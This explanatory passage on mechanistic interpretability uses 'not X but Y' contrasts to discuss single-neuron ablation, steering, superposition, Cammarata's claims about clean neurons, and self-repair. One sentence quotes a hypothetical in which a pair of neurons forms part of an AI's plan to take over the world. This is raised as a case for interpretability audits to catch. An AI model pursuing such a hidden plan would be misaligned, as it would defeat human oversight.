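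Such ratios depend heavily on the kind of text. In Boggia's English samples, three Claude models used the contrastive family 33.5 times per 10,000 words in speeches, against 14.9 for human speakers. In informal answers to questions, the models used it 1.3 times per 10,000 words and people 8.2 times. Neither difference would remain significant after correcting for the number of genres tested, which was seven, and the human speeches were much older than the models' texts. Still, a researcher who tested a neuron in only one genre could easily start from an unusually high or low rate.

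The ratios also depend on which forms the researcher counts. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing firm Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles with articles by nine models on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used well-known signs of AI writing, such as "delve", 29% less often than the human writers, but used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often. Claude Opus 5 used "less like a ... and more like" about 105 times as often as the human writers.

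A model that writes many contrasts may still be using them correctly. Peng and colleagues classified 307 of the Mandarin contrasts that models wrote, and judged 52.8% optional, meaning correct but unnecessary in context, and only 1.3% defective. Among 33 human examples, 33.3% were optional. An ablation that lowers the rate of contrasts might remove the unnecessary ones, the useful ones, or both.

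### Designing a generation test

The most direct test is to ablate the neuron throughout generation and compare the resulting texts with the intact model's. Ablating it only at the position before "but" would miss any effect on whether the model opens a contrast. Ablating throughout also captures effects that build up. A model that has written two contrasts may be more likely to write a third, so preventing an early one could prevent later ones.

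Experiments that change a model's activations usually need to leave the first token of the text alone. Many models direct much of their attention to that token and have a few extremely large activations there, so changing them can disrupt the processing of everything that follows. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) removed a direction associated with yes-or-no answers from 19 models. Removing it at every position seriously damaged some models' predictions of ordinary text, but leaving the first token unchanged prevented most of that damage. The risk of changing a single neuron depends on how active it is at the first token. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) also zeroed its neurons at every position except the first.

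In the invented example, the test needs about 11,500 sentences from each version of the model to detect the fall from 1.80% to 1.34% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 740,000 to detect the smaller fall to 1.74%. Both figures assume that sentences are independent, but sentences from the same answer are not, so the real numbers would be higher. For the same reason, many short answers to different prompts are more useful than a few long ones.

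#### Counting the whole family

The researcher should count every form in the family, because ablation might only make the model switch from one form to another. Suppose "not X but Y" falls from 1.80% to 1.34% of sentences while "X, not Y" rises from 1.00% to 1.46%. The model then draws as many contrasts as before, and the neuron affects only how it words them.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found a switch of this kind in a model that solves Sudoku puzzles. Each of 1,000 boards had two obvious moves, because two cells each had only one possible digit left. The researchers mean-ablated the neuron or neurons for the move that the model was about to make. That move's probability fell by 0.59, and most of that probability passed to the other move, whose logit hardly changed. The contrastive family may behave differently, because a writer can also drop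 the contrast, whereas Sudoku offers a small set of legal moves. Counting plain negations would be a useful extra check, since ablation would reduce those too if the neuron simply promoted "not".

Automatic counts need checking by hand. When Boggia tested a simple search for the "not ... but" pattern in Italian, 82% of its matches in model-written text were genuine, against 17% in human text, and it found only about half of the real cases. An ablation test compares two sets of model-written text, but ablation could still change the proportion of false matches. The people who check the matches should therefore see samples from both the original and ablated models without knowing which is which. They will sometimes disagree, as Boggia's two annotators agreed only moderately better than chance.

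#### Length and fluency

A rate per 10,000 words can also hide a change. Peng and colleagues split the density of a construction into three parts, which for English would be

contrasts per 10,000 words = 10,000 × share of answers with a contrast × contrasts per such answer / average answer length

Suppose that 40% of the intact model's answers contain a contrast, with an average of 1.5 contrasts in each of these, and that answers average 600 words. The density is 10 contrasts per 10,000 words. If ablation reduces the share to 30% and the average length to 450 words, and the 1.5 stays the same, the density is still 10, even though a quarter fewer answers contain a contrast. Density can also fall while the share and the number of contrasts per answer stay the same, if the ablated model writes longer answers. Reporting all three figures shows when either of these has happened.

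A fall in contrasts means little if the ablated model can no longer write properly. The researcher should compare the original and ablated models' loss on ordinary text and read samples from both, checking grammar and content. In an example from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing a large set of language neurons filled an answer about rubber bands with grammatical errors but left the physics correct.

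Using another language model to judge fluency could bias the result. Peng and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to compare answers that contained an unwarranted contrast with versions that kept only the positive half. On a scale where 0.5 is a tie and higher scores favour the contrast, Claude averaged 0.63 and GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.519. A judge like Claude might mark down the ablated model's writing because it contains fewer contrasts, and the researcher could mistake this for a loss of fluency.

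#### Random neurons in generation

The test also needs random neurons for comparison, which takes a lot of compute in free generation. With 200 random neurons and 11,500 sentences for each, the model has to write 2.3 million sentences. Researchers can reduce the compute by screening neurons under teacher forcing, including at possible openings, and generating text only for the most promising candidates and their controls. In Chawla and Dhiman's final comparison, their chosen neuron scored higher than all three random neurons, but a neuron with no special role would rank first among four a quarter of the time.

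### Pushing a neuron while the model writes

Steering usually produces more visible changes than ablation, so steering experiments are easier to run on a small sample. Chawla and Dhiman's main experiment added a vector 30% as long as the model's typical residual stream vector at that layer. Three language models then rated how distant the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering raised the average ratings from 1.08–1.17 to 2.58–2.96. Steering the random neurons with the same strength gave averages of 1.17–2.00, so part of the change may come from steering any neuron.

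The researchers also steered some replies towards distance and others towards warmth within the same conversation. Out of 24 planned changes of mood, the three raters saw the character move in the intended direction 21, 19 and 18 times. When a random neuron was steered on the same schedule, the figures were 7, 9 and 8. This is fairly strong evidence that the neuron can influence the character's stance.

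But the push also lowered coherence ratings from about 4.9 to between 4.2 and 4.6, and the character sometimes refused to answer simple questions. When asked for 9 times 6, it answered correctly in one of three attempts, compared with all three without the push. When the researchers increased the push from 0.4 to 0.5, the replies became vaguer instead of more distant. If they had rated only distance, they could have mistaken a damaged model for a guarded character.

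The effects of steering also depend on the prompt. Chawla and Dhiman tried four single-neuron recipes from an online catalogue, and none gave their character the intended style. The "Partner" recipe inserted words such as "partner" without changing how the character treated the other person. Steering with a supposed contrastive neuron could similarly fill a text with "but" without making the model draw more contrasts.

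In the Neuron Persona Library, pushing a single neuron often changed a model's answer to "Who are you?" Of the replies, 35,074 were off topic, about as many as identified the model as someone or something other than an AI.

Like other steering results, these replies don't show what the neurons do at their normal activation. To find out whether one of these neurons normally affects how the model describes itself, a researcher would have to record the neuron's activation during unsteered answers and then ablate it.

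The same applies to a neuron that makes a model write more contrasts. The researcher should first record the range of activations the neuron reaches in ordinary writing and keep the push within it. Chawla and Dhiman's method makes it easy to compare a push with natural variation, because it expresses the natural difference between guarded and eager replies in the same unit as the push. If a push within the normal range doubles the rate of contrasts but ablation leaves the rate unchanged, the neuron can promote contrasts, but the model doesn't depend on it to write them.

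## If a neuron has one readable job, does it explain a behaviour?

Even if every neuron has one readable job, a behaviour such as writing "not X but Y" could depend on hundreds of them. For years, many interpretability researchers doubted that most neurons had readable jobs. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this doubt, which he had helped to spread, was a mistake. A researcher might support his view by finding that the texts on which a neuron is most active all contain a "not" followed by a finished noun phrase. That neuron would seem to have one readable job, but the model could still rely on many others to write contrasts.

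### Polysemantic neurons, distributed representations and superposition

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to only one thing and polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. A feature is distributed if a pattern across several neurons represents it. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

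Imagine two gated neurons, A and B, in a model that keeps track of two facts. Let c be 1 if a contrast is under way and 0 if not, and let q be 1 if the sentence is a question and 0 if not. The activations are

A = c + q

B = c − q

Each neuron is polysemantic, because it responds to both contrasts and questions. The two features are also distributed, because neither neuron alone is enough to identify a contrast. If A is 1, for example, the sentence could be a contrast or a question. But there is no superposition, since the two neurons carry only two features, and a later layer can recover c exactly as (A + B) / 2.

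In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post from 2023, gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. Activations of 0.5 and 0 mean "dog", and activations of 1 and 0.5 mean "apple". If "heart" were 0.5 and 0.5, a text about a dog's heart would produce 1 and 0.5, the code for "apple". Because of this interference, the scheme works only if the concepts seldom occur together. If two independent features are each present at one position in 1,000, they occur together at one in a million.

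| Case | Polysemantic neurons? | Distributed features? | Superposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three neurons are active in contrasts and nowhere else | No | Yes | No |
| A and B carry contrast and question between them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two neurons carry five concepts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, because if a network has more features than neurons and every feature activates at least one neuron, some neuron must respond to two or more features. But a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, as A and B show.

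Polysemantic neurons can also make an ablation misleading. Suppose that A and B each add 0.1 to the logit of "but" per unit of activation. In a contrast, they add 0.2 together. In an ordinary question, A adds 0.1 and B has a negative activation that subtracts 0.1, so they cancel. If a researcher sets A to zero, only B's effect remains, and "but" becomes less likely in the question. The researcher might conclude that the model uses A to predict "but" in questions, although the two neurons together have no effect on it there.

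### Sparse probing

Researchers can look for distributed features with sparse probing. This method uses a probe like the one Harding uses to measure information, but the probe takes only a fixed number of neurons, k, as input. Researchers label a set of texts, find the k neurons that best predict the labels, test the probe on new texts, and repeat with a larger k.

Suppose that half of the test sentences contain a contrast and, independently, half are questions. The best probe using only A is right 75% of the time, because it has to guess whenever A is 1. The best probe using only B does equally well. A probe using both neurons is always right. A jump like this, from 75% at k = 1 to 100% at k = 2, indicates that the feature is distributed, but not that there is superposition, since this example has none.

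A high score at k = 1 shows only that one neuron is enough to tell contrasts from the other sentences in the test. The neuron may also respond to something the test left out, such as program code. Researchers who applied sparse probing to language models in 2023 reported clear examples of both monosemantic neurons and superposition, so the evidence didn't suggest that all neurons were alike.

### Why single neurons need not mean anything

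There is a general argument for expecting no meaning in single units, and it is clearest for the residual stream. Components read the stream through dot products, which don't change if both vectors rotate together. For example, if the stream is x = (3, 1) and a neuron has w_in = (1, 0), the dot product is 3. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives x = (−1, 3) and w_in = (0, 1), and the dot product is still 3. If everything that writes to the stream and everything that reads from it were rotated in the same way, the model would give the same output (with small adjustments for the normalisation), but every entry in the stream would have a new value. The model's behaviour therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of entries over the other, or to expect a single entry to have a meaning.

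This is called the change-of-basis argument, because a basis is the set of directions along which one measures a vector. The broader idea that a network's concepts need not correspond to individual neurons goes back at least to a 1986 paper by Paul Smolensky, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* cites.

For the neurons of an MLP layer, however, the argument is incomplete, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two ReLU neurons have inputs of 2 and 1. ReLU leaves both numbers unchanged, and rotating the result by 90 degrees gives (−1, 2). Rotating first also gives (−1, 2), but ReLU then sets the negative number to zero, which leaves (0, 2). Because the order matters, rotating the neurons changes what the layer computes. Researchers say the neurons form a privileged basis. The same is true of gated neurons, each of which multiplies its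 own two dot products.

The nonlinearity can also lead training to align neurons with useful distinctions. Let n be 1 if a negation came earlier and e be 1 if a noun phrase has just ended. The activation ReLU(n + e − 1) is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise, so one neuron can compute this "and", which no purely linear component can do.

This is a reason to expect some meaningful neurons, but it doesn't guarantee any. The rest of the model receives only the sum of what the neurons write, so two neurons that are hard to label, like A and B, can add up to a clean signal for contrast. Whether real neurons are mostly like the "and" neuron or like A and B is an empirical question.

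### Cammarata's case against superposition

Much of the early evidence that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues presented it as a case of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. Superposition became the leading explanation. If that explanation was right, researchers could learn almost nothing about the network from which things a neuron grouped together, because the network could have grouped them in many other ways almost as well.

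Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. Results were mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that by 2024–2025, teams analysing the same model were finding different sets of features, and a feature labelled "God" might be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

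Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, thinks that he and others misread the original evidence, and that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. These cases are better evidence for the V-shape explanation than the cats and cars are, because we wouldn't expect them if the neuron had simply combined two unrelated concepts.

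According to HeadTopics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This raises the disjunction problem from the discussion of representation again, because "V shape" and "cat, car or something similarly pointed" fit most of the same images. To test which description is better, a researcher could compare the neuron's response to cats and cars with its response to plain V shapes of the same size and angle. If the cats and cars activated it much more strongly, "V shape" would describe only part of its job.

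The retraining experiments are harder to dismiss. Cammarata at first found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. With later improvements to the architecture, and the same model size and training data, he judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones had coarser neurons. A small network had one car neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. This counts against the view that networks combine unrelated things when they run out of neurons, because the smallest versions should then have had the most jumbled neurons.

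He also reconsiders the circuit that first suggested superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. If he is right, the pattern over the dog neurons would fail the criterion of use, even if it carried information about cars.

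#### Recursive generalization

Some neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to a process he calls recursive generalization. As training continues, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something closely related, and then to something else from there. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the letters "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would probably call it polysemantic.

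In another case, he found a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying he thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them, and the Bengali also fitted once he translated it.

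If Cammarata is right about recursive generalization, each new meaning should appear during training after an older, related one, whereas superposition should produce no such order. Researchers can check this by saving copies of a model as it trains, and Cammarata says he has found this order everywhere he has looked.

A chain of related steps can connect almost any two meanings. "Not X but Y" is related to "no choice but to", which is related to a lack of options, which is related to locked doors. A researcher needs to know how often people find such a chain by chance. One control would be to pair meanings from different neurons at random, mix these pairs with real ones, and ask judges who don't know which is which to look for a connection. If the judges found connections almost as often in the random pairs as in the real ones, the chains would be weak evidence.

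Recursive generalization could also explain an uneven effect across the contrastive family. A neuron might start with "not X but Y" and extend to "not only X but also Y", but never to "X, not Y". It would then have one main job and an offshoot, but still cover only part of the family.

### How many neurons have one job?

Cammarata's estimates for language models come from preliminary audits. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a large open model from Alibaba, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for much larger models and plans to give details in a companion paper.

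By contrast, a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Thezvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because the 2023 figure came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning.

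GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different standard for what counts as interpretable, or both. Sampling error is a minor concern, because the 70% comes from 500 randomly chosen neurons and has a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 74%. A stricter judge might rate fewer of those neurons interpretable.

The Qwen3-32B estimate is also for poles, not whole neurons. The gated neuron described earlier, whose positive activations occurred on minus signs and whose strongest negative activation occurred on "it wasn't until 1817", could count as two poles with one job each, although the neuron responds to two unrelated things. Counting poles is reasonable because positive and negative activations have opposite effects on the residual stream. But if 90% of poles had one job, and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of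 neurons would have one job at each pole, and many of those neurons would have two different jobs.

#### Strong and weak activations

Cammarata says the figure depends heavily on the activation threshold. Counting weaker activations tends to add related things to the list of what a neuron responds to. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. When he counts only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, although his samples are small.

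Errors in the tools can also produce misleading evidence against his claim. The Titanic neuron sometimes seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool analysed only the preceding words, while the neuron's activity often predicted that "boat" would come next. Cammarata recommends treating any single score as a rough guide.

Weak activations matter more for explaining a behaviour than for choosing a label. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 at 100 positions, all of them contrasts, and 0.5 at 10,000 other positions. The strong activations add up to 500 and the weak ones to 5,000. A label based on the strongest examples would describe them accurately but miss about 91% of what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

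### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata describes one neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. That may be a single, very specific idea, but a description that long could also combine several things that have little to do with each other.

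The essay contains a partial reply. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata proposes treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats them similarly. That may be true, but it needs evidence beyond the meanings sharing a neuron. If sharing a neuron proved that meanings were similar, no neuron could ever count as an arbitrary mixture.

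The neuron's output could provide such evidence. On one pole, a neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, whichever meaning is present. If that vector improves predictions after both "diy" and "do it yourself", perhaps by making "project" more likely, the grouping is useful to the model. If it improves predictions after one and worsens them after the other, the grouping probably exists only in the researcher's description.

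Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were correct. Hindustan Times reports that he doubts reading neurons can guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The worry is serious because a million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, too many to check by hand, even before counting larger combinations.

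If a later neuron detects pointed objects together with socks, that neuron should have a readable job too, and an audit would find it. But a combination can also change the output without any neuron detecting it. Suppose "and" leads "but" by 1.5 logits, and two neurons with different jobs each add 1 logit to "but". If only one of them is active, "and" remains the most likely word. If both are active, "but" overtakes it, even though no neuron detects that both are active.

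Other researchers questioned the essay's importance more broadly. Christopher Potts of Stanford, who worked on the filler-gap study described earlier, called it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processes. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

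Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% need not conflict, because researchers could know what activates most neurons and still know very little about how they work together. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The retraining results are good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, but the figures for language models will be much weaker evidence until other researchers can apply the same standard and reach similar counts.

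### One job per neuron does not mean one neuron per behaviour

Even if every neuron in a model has one readable job, a single behaviour may depend on many neurons. A model could need hundreds of them to produce one construction, such as "not X but Y". Conversely, a model could rely on a single neuron for that construction even if the neuron also responded to minus signs in program code.

This could happen, for example, if the neurons divide the construction by content. Suppose a model has 300 contrastive neurons, each for a different kind of thing that the speaker rejects. One is active after "not" followed by the name of a musical instrument, another after "not" followed by a colour, and so on. Each raises the logit of "but" by 2 when active. Every neuron has a clear job and is inactive outside contrasts.

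Removing the instrument neuron lowers the probability of "but" after "She plays not the violin" from 0.25 to about 0.04. A researcher who tested only sentences about instruments would think this was *the* neuron for "not X but Y". Across an equal mix of all 300 kinds of sentence, the neuron's average effect on the log-odds of "but" would be less than 0.01. To remove the model's preference for "but" in every kind of sentence, the researcher would have to ablate all 300 neurons.

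Hundreds of neurons active in the same sentence could also share the work. Suppose 200 neurons are active after "She plays not the violin". One responds to an earlier negation, one to the end of a noun phrase, one to musical instruments and one to formal prose, and the rest have equally readable jobs. Each adds 0.02 to the logit of "but". Together they add 4, which raises the probability of "but" from 0.6% to 25%. Removing any one of them lowers that probability only to about 24.6%. No neuron in this group has the job "contrast", so searching the labels for that word would find none of them.

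These two models are invented extremes, and a real model could combine them. Readable neurons would make either arrangement easier to discover, because a researcher could see what each neuron contributes. In the second model, activation patching between "not" and "both" sentences would identify the neurons that respond to the negation, and their labels would explain why they differed. But explaining why the model predicts "but" would still require the full list of neurons in the group, along with what each one adds and when.

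There is some evidence that we need such lists for real models even when individual neurons are fairly readable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. But it still took about 100 neurons to control subject-verb agreement, which is a much simpler pattern than the contrastive family.

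Cammarata doesn't claim that each behaviour has its own neuron either. In another passage that thezvi quotes, he says that "deception" is a useful starting point, but that a model's deceptive behaviour probably has building blocks that researchers can discover only by looking inside. He also says that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. Narrower neurons are likely to make the list of building blocks longer. If a small model has one neuron for "not X but Y" and a large one has a separate neuron for each kind of X, the large model's neurons are easier to label, but each accounts for a smaller share of the contrasts the model writes.

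## Why does a behaviour often survive the loss of one neuron?

After a researcher ablates a neuron, the model may go on writing "not X but Y" as before. The neuron may be irrelevant to the construction, or its effect may be one of many small contributions that the model adds up. Another neuron may be able to produce the same effect, later layers may compensate for the loss, or the construction may depend mostly on attention. Removing one neuron and measuring one number rarely shows which of these explanations is right.

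### Many small contributions

Many neurons may each contribute a little to the behaviour, as in the earlier example of 200 neurons that each slightly raise the logit of "but". Suppose "but" has a probability of 0.5 without a group of 100 neurons, and each of them adds 0.03 to the log-odds of "but". With all 100, its probability is about 0.953, and removing one lowers it to about 0.951.

The scale of measurement matters when the researcher removes more neurons. Removing each group of ten lowers the log-odds by exactly 0.3, as expected if the neurons' contributions add. But removing the first ten lowers the probability by 1.6 percentage points, and removing the last ten lowers it by 7.4, so someone who looked only at probabilities might conclude that the remaining neurons had compensated for the first ten.

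### Redundancy and joint need

Contributions don't always add up. Suppose that neurons A and B both have an activation of 1 when a negation came earlier, and that two later neurons together compute

ReLU(A + B) − ReLU(A + B − 1)

Suppose a model computes a value that is 1 if neuron A, neuron B or both are active, and 0 if neither is, and that a value of 1 adds 2 logits to "but". When both neurons are active, ablating either one alone changes nothing, but ablating both lowers the probability of "but" from 0.25 to about 0.04. The null result for A is correct when the rest of the model is intact, but it doesn't show that A is irrelevant.

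The opposite happens if the behaviour depends on both neurons. Suppose A responds to an earlier negation, B responds to the end of a noun phrase, and a later neuron computes ReLU(A + B − 1), the "and" from the previous section. Ablating any one of the three neurons removes the full 2 logits, so the effects would add up to 300% if the researcher read them as shares of the behaviour.

The table compares the possibilities for two neurons that raise "but" by 2 logits between them.

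| How A and B combine | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Joint loss minus the two single losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 1 logit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both are necessary | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The last column is a simple case of the interaction measure that Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) use in *Conditional Co-Ablation* to study backup components. The measure distinguishes the three cases, but a model has too many pairs of neurons to calculate it for all of them. Gong and colleagues therefore remove components already known to be important, then look for other components whose ablation has a larger effect than before.

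They tested this on a well-studied task in GPT-2 Small. The prompt mentions Mary and John going to a store, then ends with John giving a drink to someone, and the model should answer "Mary". Three attention heads normally help write the correct name. Removing all three lowers the 2.57-logit margin between the two names by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

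The method ranked these eight heads well above most of the other 133 candidates, with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating each head in the intact model gave a ranking that scored only 0.603. When Gong and colleagues began by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. The result therefore depends on which heads they removed first, not just on how much damage the removal did.

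They also prove that the usual tests can miss a backup, because a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. No score calculated from these measurements can tell the two apart. Their own method can, but only if the researcher knows which component to remove first. If two neurons are fully redundant, ablating them one at a time won't identify either as a starting point.

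### Self-repair

In the first example with neurons A and B, removing A does not change B's output. In self-repair, later components do change their output after an ablation, which makes up for part of what the model has lost. *The Hydra Effect* named this phenomenon in 2023 after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Its experiments removed whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter model in DeepMind's Chinchilla family while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts.

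When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was a middle one, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logits. Earlier researchers had suspected that backup behaviour came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so its backup behaviour must have another cause.

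Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This compensation is called self-repair. Researchers have found it in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and predicted the correct token better without the head.

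#### Repair by normalisation

Part of this repair needs no backup. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream vector shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and all the logits grow. Suppose that the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and that the smaller divisor makes every logit 2% larger. Removing the head leaves 14.5, which normalisation raises to 14.79, so the token loses 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

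The size of this repair depends on the metric. If the highest-scoring incorrect token has a logit of 12, rescaling raises that logit by 0.24, so the correct token gains only 0.06 relative to it. Measuring the difference between the two logits would therefore show much less self-repair than measuring the correct token's logit alone.

#### Backups or counterweights?

Another part of self-repair comes from a few neurons that partly cancel what earlier components have written. Rushing and Nanda found that different neurons did this on different prompts, and they doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues for a single explanation, that much of what looks like a response to damage is a cancellation that was already taking place.

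If one neuron adds 1 logit to "but" and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 for every logit the first one adds, their net contribution is 0.3 logits. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so "but" loses 0.3 logits instead of 1. By the definition above, this counts as 0.7 logits of repair, although no backup has switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call a component like the later neuron a counterweight.

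To test this idea, they asked four models whether statements were true or false. They found one or two neurons in each model that strongly affected the answer, then moved those neurons' activations step by step towards their values for a matched statement with the opposite truth value. A backup that switches on after damage should change little at first and then jump, while a counterweight should change steadily from the start.

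They found a reliable straight-line relationship in 68 of the 81 later components they examined. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the signal, and the other 16 passed it on. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the results at intermediate settings fairly well, explaining between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. In the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

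This is good evidence that some apparent repair already happens in the intact model. It doesn't show that dormant backups are rare, because Ahmad and colleagues studied only one answer token and chose the 81 components for their output weights, which related to truth or falsity. They attribute at most 4.5% of the changes they checked to normalisation, far below the earlier estimate of 30%. This may be partly because they measured a difference between logits, in which much of the rescaling cancels out.

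Not every behaviour seems to have a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that four models used to distinguish living from non-living things, then searched the remaining connections for a replacement. The search recovered almost nothing. It could have missed a replacement spread over many more connections, but the result is evidence that a model cannot always compensate for a lost circuit.

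For a contrastive neuron, a researcher can check whether the total effect is smaller than the direct effect. If the neuron directly adds 0.3 to the logit of "but" and ablation lowers that logit by 0.3, there is no sign of net repair. If ablation lowers it by only 0.1, later components have offset two-thirds of the loss. Path patching can then help identify those components.

### Work done by attention

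A behaviour may also survive because the neuron performed only a late and minor step. *How Language Models Process Negation* traces most of the important steps for phrases such as "not an amphibian" to attention. The study used 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is" and "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is". For each pair, it compared the logits of two answers, one suited to each prompt, such as "dog" and "frog".

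Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer in 95.2% of the positive prompts but only 50.5% of the negative ones. Mistral-7B's figures were 96.3% and 45.2%. In at least 95% of the pairs, "not" still moved both models' preferences in the right direction, though often not far enough for them to prefer the right answer. The models therefore process the negation, but something else often outweighs it.

The researchers located the steps in several ways:

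- They trained a simple classifier to detect "not" from the residual stream at the end of the negated phrase. It was almost perfect by layer 4, so early attention must have copied information about "not" to that position.
- They then prevented attention at the last position from reading anything except the first token and the current one. Doing this around layer 14 of Llama sharply reduced accuracy on negative prompts. Doing it around layer 17 improved accuracy, and doing it much later made little difference.
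- They also replaced attention outputs in the negative prompt with those from the positive prompt and counted how often the model's preference flipped. This confirmed the importance of middle layers in both models.

The improvement around layer 17 suggests that some attention heads counteract the negation, perhaps by promoting "frog" because it often occurs near "amphibian". When the researchers restricted attention from a chosen layer onward, accuracy on negative prompts rose to 67.8% in Llama and 65.9% in Mistral. They chose the best layer using the same prompts, so these figures may be slightly too high. Removing a component can evidently improve a behaviour if the component belongs to a competing mechanism.

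The researchers also tested whether the middle attention layers only suppress the negated concept or carry a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not a gas" promotes "solid". They multiplied the attention outputs by the unembedding matrix and had a language model examine the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed tokens. At least one layer promoted a word related to the whole negated phrase in over 80% of the examples, and at least one suppressed a word related to the negated concept in over 30%. This test is lenient because a match in any of nine layers counted, but promotion was much more common than suppression.

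MLPs between about layers 17 and 25 help turn the information into a specific answer, and earlier ones may help build the representation of the phrase before attention moves it. But the model can't use the negation at the last position unless attention moves it there. If contrasts work similarly, a late neuron for "but" is one of several neurons that could use that information. Removing it leaves the information in the residual stream, where the others can still use it.

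### Neurons that indicate a process without controlling it

Some neurons may be informative about what a model is doing without having much effect on it. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes seven such neurons among the 3,072 in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. They are active on most tokens, and the number active at once indicates whether the layer will help predict the next token. The MLP raised the probability of the correct next token by an average of 18.7 percentage points when none of the seven was active, and lowered it by 2.0 points when all of them were.

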